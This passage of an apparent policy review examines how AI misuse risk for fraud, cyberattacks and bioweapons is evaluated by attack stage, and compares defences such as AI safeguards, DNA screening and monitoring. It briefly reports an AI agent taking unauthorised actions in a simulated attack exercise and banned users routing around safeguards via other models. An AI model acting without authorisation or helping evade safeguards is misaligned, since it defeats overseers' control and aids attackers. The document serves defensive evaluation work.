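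The researchers divided each crime into six stages, drawing partly on crime-script research: planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. Each stage has an opening question and a follow-up, so a full sequence has 12 prompts. Separate versions cover a lone offender with little technical skill, a lone offender with more, and an organised group. Police and policy experts reviewed the stages, scenarios, prompts and marking scheme. Involving investigators this early is probably the best feature of the design, because they know which parts of a crime cause offenders trouble.

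Mai and colleagues tested 14 models in 20,088 combinations of prompt, model and settings, running each five times. An AI grader scored the responses on two six-point scales. One measured whether an offender could use the answer immediately, and the other whether it went beyond what a web search would provide. On the first scale, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. On the second, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Only 5.6% of responses contained material that was ready to use or better. They conclude that the models gave minimal practical help with these crimes.

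That conclusion applies to models from 2024 and 2025 answering in text. It also partly reflects refusals, which get the lowest mark. Two models without the usual safety training gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their responses, so some low scores reflect refusal more than inability. The study doesn't measure uplift, because nobody tried to use the answers and experts judged from experience what a search would find. Mai and colleagues also fixed the prompts in advance, which makes the models easier to compare, but a real offender who got a bad answer would ask something else.

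The published results compare models, types of fraud and types of offender, but not the six stages. Readers therefore can't tell whether the models were better at helping with evasion than with planning, the kind of difference a test divided into stages could show most easily.

### From a test score to a risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a capability score is only part of a risk assessment. An assessor has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides some evidence about frequency, since attackers won't use a model that doesn't work. But attackers also need a reason to adopt the model, such as lower costs, more victims or a better chance of avoiding defences.

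Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Researchers had shown that models could write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's phishing count dropped suddenly when a free domain registration service closed. So the difficulty of writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. Writing them well may not even help. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make their messages implausible so that only the most gullible people reply.

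They admit that slow adoption could also explain the 2023 figures, and Anthropic's banned accounts show that many attackers have since started using AI. But their general point still holds, because a high score on a step that was never difficult is weak evidence of risk.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to convert benchmark scores into probabilities for one step, creating malware. They told cybersecurity experts to assume that a criminal group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then showed the experts five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and asked them to estimate, for each task, the group's chance of success if that were the hardest one its model could solve. The estimates were 30–35% for models of the time and 40–65% for a model that had mastered the benchmark.

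The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed more as the tasks got harder. On the fourth task, the three remaining experts in the first group settled on 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the second both chose 33%. From the same evidence, the first group estimated an uplift of about 33 percentage points and the second estimated 8. The first group thought many criminals lacked the skills the task required, while the second thought real malware work was much messier than a self-contained puzzle. Murray and colleagues call this problem the inference gap. They conclude that building more puzzles won't close it, and recommend tests closer to real use, such as uplift trials.

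A larger project, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine whole attack scenarios. Like the GovAI model, it multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. It also has a neat way to show which factor is responsible for an increase. Each factor's contribution is

ln(value with AI ÷ value without AI),

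which the researchers then express as a share of the total. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts and quadruples the chance of success, so that risk rises eightfold. Attempts account for ln 2 ÷ ln 8, or one third of the increase, and the chance of success accounts for the other two thirds. The answer doesn't depend on which change the analyst considers first. Across the nine scenarios, no single factor was consistently the most important.

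Murray and colleagues describe these results as illustrative. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and language models simulating experts estimated it in the rest. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the models' estimates. The researchers also had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people), so they used scores from technical tasks. Even in cybersecurity, data on failed attacks and on success at each step are scarce, because attackers reveal little and victims often don't disclose attacks.

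### Rehearsing a whole attack

Cyber evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by letting a model attempt an entire attack. AISI has a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

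A model's results on separate tasks can be a poor guide to how well it will carry out a whole attack. The security company Irregular, which made *CyScenarioBench*, distinguishes tests of single tasks, sequences of steps and complete campaigns. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to three other models on self-contained tasks but solved none of the longer scenarios. These failures suggest that tests of single tasks overestimate operational risk, since a model that can't connect the steps is less dangerous than its task scores imply. Irregular instead writes that such tests underestimate the risk because they hide these failures.

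AISI's simulations start after the attacker has got into the network and have no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so they are a poor test of concealment. Irregular's scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who may become suspicious, so evaluators can use them to test some forms of concealment. Simulations also need careful containment. In an exercise where AISI ran seven models 122 times, an AI agent took actions that nobody had authorised.

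### Where the comparison with biology fails

A simulated network can run the same software as a real one, so breaking into it closely resembles a real attack. Nobody can safely rehearse releasing a pathogen, and a written plan is a much weaker substitute for a rehearsal.

Researchers also have far fewer biological plots to study, and this difference is just as important. Guru and colleagues had 832 accounts from one company in one year, while the database behind the Amazon trial contained 89 biological plots in all. That is too few to estimate success rates for each stage and each type of attacker.

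Failure also has different consequences. A fraudster whose message fails can send another, so a model that only speeds up the work could still lead to many more victims. Someone planning a biological attack would make few attempts, so saving time matters less than getting past an obstacle. A stage's share of the cost may therefore be a poor guide to its importance, because a cheap stage could still stop nearly everyone.

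"Evasion" means different things in cyberattacks and biological attacks. In a cyberattack, it often means hiding software from security programs, which evaluators can run in a test. A biological attacker would have to hide from people over a long period. The high demand for help with evasion among Anthropic's banned users is a reason to test concealment in biology, but it isn't evidence that models would be good at it.

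To assess real-world risk, Lukošiūtė and Swanda want researchers to concentrate on capabilities that attackers are likely to adopt, and to learn from what attackers actually do. That is good advice for phishing, where defenders can watch the trend and respond, but in biology the first clear sign of adoption might be an attack. They also consider the counterargument that broad capability tests provide early warning of threats nobody can predict. It is much stronger for biological attacks than for phishing.

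### Which lessons survive

The design of the fraud study would transfer most easily, because it needs only text. Evaluators could ask a model a sequence of questions covering every broad stage and publish a score for each stage. Investigators as well as biologists could review the questions. Evaluators could share the questions only with verified researchers, as Mai and colleagues did. They should also add a group of people using search alone, which the fraud study lacked.

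Experts could also estimate how much time and money each stage would take without AI before anyone decides what to test. For biology, these estimates would be judgements about attacks that have mostly never happened, so a rough ranking of the stages would reflect the uncertainty better than exact figures. The ranking should include how often each stage would stop an attacker altogether.

Evaluators should also test the links between stages. Gupta and colleagues scored each stage separately, so they couldn't tell whether mistakes would build up. A trial could report two scores for each stage, with and without mistakes carried over from earlier stages.

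AI companies could publish counts of biological misuse by broad stage, as Anthropic did for cyberattacks. The counts would be small, and many suspicious conversations would turn out to be innocent, so the counts couldn't support a trend like the rise from 33% to 56%. But they could show whether people who appeared to intend harm were asking about stages that nobody had tested.

Inferring real-world risk from a benchmark score is even harder in biology than in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experts' estimates of the uplift implied by the same benchmark result differed by a factor of four, even though their field has thousands of incidents to learn from. Anyone who turns a biology score into a probability of attack should expect at least as much disagreement and publish the individual estimates along with the average.

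## Where would intervention do the most good?

Nobody needs an exact estimate of the risk to choose a defence, but they do need some way of comparing one defence with another. Situational crime prevention suggests two questions to ask about any point in an attack, and biosecurity policy adds two more:

1. Does every route to the attack pass through this point?
2. Could a blocked attacker switch to something that works as well?
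3. How early would the defence act?
4. What would it cost legitimate users?

A defence also has to be practical. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) collects proposals from many sources and arranges them along the steps of creating a biological threat, partly because most earlier reports had covered only one or a few defences.

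The criteria for choosing where to intervene often conflict. Early defences leave the most time to respond, but at that point almost everyone who asks a question about biology or buys laboratory supplies is innocent. Evidence of bad intent gets stronger as an attack approaches, but there is less time to act on it.

### Four kinds of defence

| Defence | Broad stages it can affect | When it acts | Main cost to legitimate users |
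|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and monitoring by AI companies | Any stage the attacker asks about | From the first question | Refused questions, less privacy |
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Acquisition | Before production | Delay, paperwork, possibly higher prices |
| Reports of suspicious behaviour, and law enforcement | Any stage at which somebody notices something | Up to release | Investigations of innocent people |
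| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | Aftermath, and ideation if they deter attackers | Mostly after release | Very little beyond public spending |

AI safeguards could cover the most stages. In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, matched defences to steps in a simplified attack in its report *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Safeguards on AI models applied to six of the steps, and DNA screening applied to one. AI safeguards are therefore one of the few defences that could interfere with target selection or plans for concealment, but only if developers build and test them for those stages, which most published tests don't cover.

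How much restrictions hinder legitimate users depends on the kind of model. Batalis thinks it may be acceptable for a chatbot to withhold some information about past attacks, even if this inconveniences a few biosecurity researchers. Specialised biological design tools are harder to restrict, because an attacker would want the same abilities that scientists use.

Law enforcement covers the operational stages best, since it doesn't depend on which tools or materials the attacker uses. Batalis points out that once someone has prepared a weapon, the main remaining safeguard is for police or intelligence agencies to find out and intervene before its release. Between a fifth and three-quarters of lone attackers, depending on the study, disclose something about their plans, which helps these agencies. Batalis suggests, among other measures, appointing a national intelligence manager for biological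 threats, because the relevant information is spread across many agencies.

Disease surveillance is the last intervention to take effect, but it covers every route to an outbreak, including laboratory accidents and natural infections, and it benefits the public even if nobody attacks. Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) gives detection, attribution and response as much prominence as prevention. Its author, former White House homeland security adviser Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, wants a nationwide early warning system and faster ways to trace an outbreak to its source, according to Executive Functions' *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*.

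These measures might also work much earlier, by discouraging people from attempting an attack. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for building layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons become demonstrably effective. A rapid response to outbreaks may be one source of deterrence. This seems plausible for an attacker who wants an epidemic and expects to fail, but less so for someone who would be satisfied with causing panic.

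Righetti's risk model suggests that the stage at which a defence acts matters less than it seems to. The model multiplies its parameters, so halving any one of them halves the expected deaths. A late defence that removes half the harm is therefore worth as much as an early one that stops half the attackers. The choice between them then depends on cost, side benefits and how confident we are that each would achieve that reduction.

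### The law on DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. Batalis breaks the customer check into three questions: whether the person is who they claim to be, has suitable credentials and has a valid use for the order. Answering them takes time and money, and is hardest when the customer is a new company or a small foreign institution that the supplier has never heard of. The checks would therefore burden legitimate scientists at those places more than scientists at famous universities.

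*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how screening in the United States moved from a voluntary practice to the subject of executive action and proposed legislation. Federal bodies issued three main sets of guidance between 2010 and 2024. The last of these let scientists spend federal research grants only at suppliers that attested to screening. In May 2025, an executive order required officials to revise or replace it.

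A new U.S. DNA screening policy had appeared by 23 November 2026, when Newsroom America listed it in a technology news round-up. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* describes the policy as workable for federally funded science. Congress has not yet passed a law covering everyone else, though NTI notes that the text for one exists. Screening in the United States is therefore a condition of public funding but otherwise voluntary.

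Hopkins cites industry support as one reason for the policy's political momentum. CSIS reports that suppliers find screening expensive. If screening is voluntary, suppliers that screen pay for it while their competitors can save the money. A universal rule would remove that disadvantage.

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel initiatives. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread further without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that wanted American customers would have to comply. This route is promising, but the United States would first need a binding rule for its own market.

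### What monitoring can reveal about intent

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for work that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

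In the first case, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application because the proposed research would have made a virus more dangerous. Scientists sometimes do such research to develop vaccines, but Anthropic became more suspicious because the work was to take place at a military institute. Its concern grew when its investigators found a hidden, unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

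In the fifth case, a researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme. The request could be a sign of a weapons programme, but it could equally reflect ordinary official secrecy or a scientist's fear of being beaten to publication.

Anthropic also gives a historical reason why intent is hard to determine. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Even a perfect record of what such a researcher believed would not have revealed the purpose of the work. People who state a harmful aim openly are easier to catch, but Anthropic considers this openness a sign that they aren't very sophisticated.

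The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes the cases as "potential plots". This goes further than the evidence, since Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic could still ban users for breaching its regional limits, which is much easier to check, and it gives this as the reason in two of the five cases. A domestic attacker with an ordinary account would not have breached those limits.

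The attackers that monitoring has to find are also very rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 10 million users are planning an attack. A system that flags 90% of plotters and 0.1% of innocent users would flag 9 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flagged user in a thousand would be a plotter, so the company would need other evidence to tell them apart. Anthropic's own search gives some idea of the problem. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

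Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't protect advanced biological research, and that developers should offer the most sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified. The argument is convincing, but verification has the same drawbacks here as in DNA screening. It also can't prove a user's intent, although knowing who someone is provides useful evidence of it.

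All five cases concern scientific work, such as planning studies, analysing data and writing applications. None, as Anthropic describes them, involves choosing a target or releasing anything. The users were hiding their location or the nature of their research, not an attack. The cases therefore provide no evidence about whether monitoring would catch someone seeking help with the operational stages. Anthropic also selected them from the most notable activity it detected, so we can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

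### Will blocked attackers switch?

The usual objection to situational crime prevention is displacement, in which a blocked offender changes method, place or target and commits a crime anyway. If displacement were complete, a defence would prevent no crime while still inconveniencing everyone.

Anthropic's first case is good evidence that displacement happens. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days and also arranged for sensitive biology requests to go to other companies' models. The people involved were determined and had paying customers, so they had strong reasons to persist.

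The second case supports the usual reply that the alternative may be less useful to the offender. Anthropic's safeguards confined a researcher to its weakest models, and the company estimates that those models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The researcher kept working but lost much of the benefit. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, so the estimate isn't independent, but it is consistent with what those older models could do.

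An invented example shows how much partial displacement can achieve. Suppose 100 would-be attackers rely on a tool that gives each a 10% chance of success, and a safeguard then blocks it:

| Response to the safeguard | People | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 30 | 0% | 0 |
| Switch to a worse tool | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| Get around the safeguard | 10 | 10% | 1 |
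| Total | 100 | | 2.2 |

Seventy of the 100 attackers carry on, yet the expected number of successes falls from 10 to 2.2. The share of attackers who switch is therefore a poor measure of whether an intervention has failed. A better measure would be how much worse their new method is. Real figures for biological attacks don't exist and would be very hard to collect.

There is some indirect evidence from fraud. Lukošiūtė and Swanda noted that phishing dropped after a free domain registration service closed, which suggests that at least some scammers did not immediately find an equally good substitute. But a fraudster after quick money may give up more easily than someone committed to an attack.

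Displacement can also do harm that this arithmetic leaves out. A user who leaves a company that monitors misuse may move to one that doesn't, and investigators would then lose a source of warning. This is a reason for AI companies to share what they learn about banned users, as Anthropic did. It is also a reason for rules to cover a whole industry, because fewer good substitutes remain as more suppliers or developers adopt a defence.

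### A few chokepoints or many layers?

CSIS calls AI safeguards and DNA screening "two critical choke points". The case for concentrating on a few such points is that money and political attention are limited, an attacker has to complete every necessary stage, and one excellent defence at such a stage could be worth more than several mediocre ones. Concentration also spares legitimate scientists a new check at every step of their work.

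Few points of intervention lie on every route to a biological attack, so few are strictly chokepoints. Batalis notes that nobody needs AI to produce a pathogen or toxin, and warns against relying too heavily on DNA screening to prevent every biological risk. She prefers layered defences, and argues that policymakers shouldn't reject a measure that reduces risk just because it doesn't eliminate it. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also agreed on layered defences that include AI safeguards and DNA screening.

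RAND made the most detailed case for layered safeguards in August 2026. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND proposed nine strategies to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (October 2026) describes the same RAND report, so the two accounts are not independent support for layering. RAND considered only events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic and concentrated on preventing a release.

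RAND mainly argues that different defences stop different attackers. It sorted attackers into six profiles, from individuals with few resources to states nearly as advanced as the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme can usually get both, so defenders have to deter it instead. Some ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. These differences may explain why the state-supported scientists in Anthropic's cases were so persistent. They also mean that evidence from those cases could make safeguards look less useful against novices than they are.

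Layered defences probably won't fail independently, because skilled attackers are more likely to pass every one. If they did, four defences that each stop half of attackers would let through 0.5⁴, or about 6%, compared with 10% for a single defence that stops 90%. But suppose one attacker in ten is skilled enough to have a 90% chance of passing each defence, while the others have about a 46% chance. Each defence would still stop half of the attackers if it faced all of them, but about 10% would get through all four, no better than the single strong defence. Nearly two-thirds of those who got through would be the skilled ones.

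Layers of defense are therefore most valuable when they test different things. A scientist with excellent credentials might pass several customer checks, so adding another would help little. The same person might still tell a friend too much or alarm a colleague. Combining technical controls with ways to notice suspicious behavior should give more protection than adding more controls around the laboratory stages.

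Layers can also share information. RAND proposes pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, because a pattern may be visible only when they are combined. An unusual chatbot conversation or an unusual DNA order means little on its own, but both from the same person in the same month would deserve a closer look. But such a system would also put many innocent scientists' questions and purchases in one place, so it would need strict limits on who could search it and why.

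The two camps disagree mainly about what to do first, since CSIS presents its chokepoints as parts of a layered defence. AI safeguards and DNA screening seem reasonable places to start, because both act before anyone has made a weapon and companies already operate them. But neither replaces the police or public health agencies, which can respond to attackers who never use AI or order DNA.

### Have results by stage changed any decision?

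AI companies have changed what they do in response to test results, but mostly through overall judgements about a model. CSIS describes an Anthropic trial of planning and acquisition in which a score of 80% would have signalled a substantial increase in risk. One employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91%, but the average stayed below 80%. Anthropic adopted stricter protections for a later model, Claude Opus 4, after outside testers found the model's answers on some weapons-related topics more accurate and complete.

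Anthropic gives a different reason for its newest safeguards. Evaluations had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not give meaningful help to sophisticated users doing dangerous research. The company can no longer be sure of this for current models, so it restricted a wide range of biological questions. It did not base that decision on a trial measuring uplift at a particular stage.

SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra comes closer to a decision based on one stage, since it led OpenAI to replace a version that rarely refused a task on supplier checks. But it tested willingness to help at the acquisition stage, not uplift. Amazon's developer also added safeguards and retested its model after a whole-plan trial, but it was responding to a result for one type of weapon.

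Uplift trials have also influenced policy advice. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. The report also made AI the sixteenth technology priority in the commission's programme. The trials it cites at least provide a result for one stage, acquisition. But the commission's statement is too broad as a description of the field, because the much larger Amazon trial found no material uplift for biological plans as a whole.

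Nobody in these examples acted on a measured increase in success at target selection, deployment or concealment, because few trials have measured it. Developers and governments are therefore choosing defences for those stages from general reasoning.

Governments sometimes have to start building a defence before a trial has proved uplift. The longer a defence takes to build, the less proof anyone should demand before starting. According to ScholarPeer, the hardest of RAND's nine defences would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. New AI models appear every few months, so a government that waited for proof before starting on a defence that slow would finish far too late. A developer can change a model's safeguards in weeks, so it can reasonably wait for more specific evidence.

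In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) wants clear triggers for action, agreed before a crisis, in addition to voluntary safeguards. Results for each stage of an attack would suit such triggers well because they indicate which defence to strengthen. If a trial showed that a model made people much better at planning acquisition, its developer could warn DNA suppliers. If it showed the same for concealment, the developer could increase its monitoring and brief the police. A trigger for concealment would have to rely on experts' grades for written plans, so whoever sets it would need to decide beforehand how large a rise in those grades would call for action.
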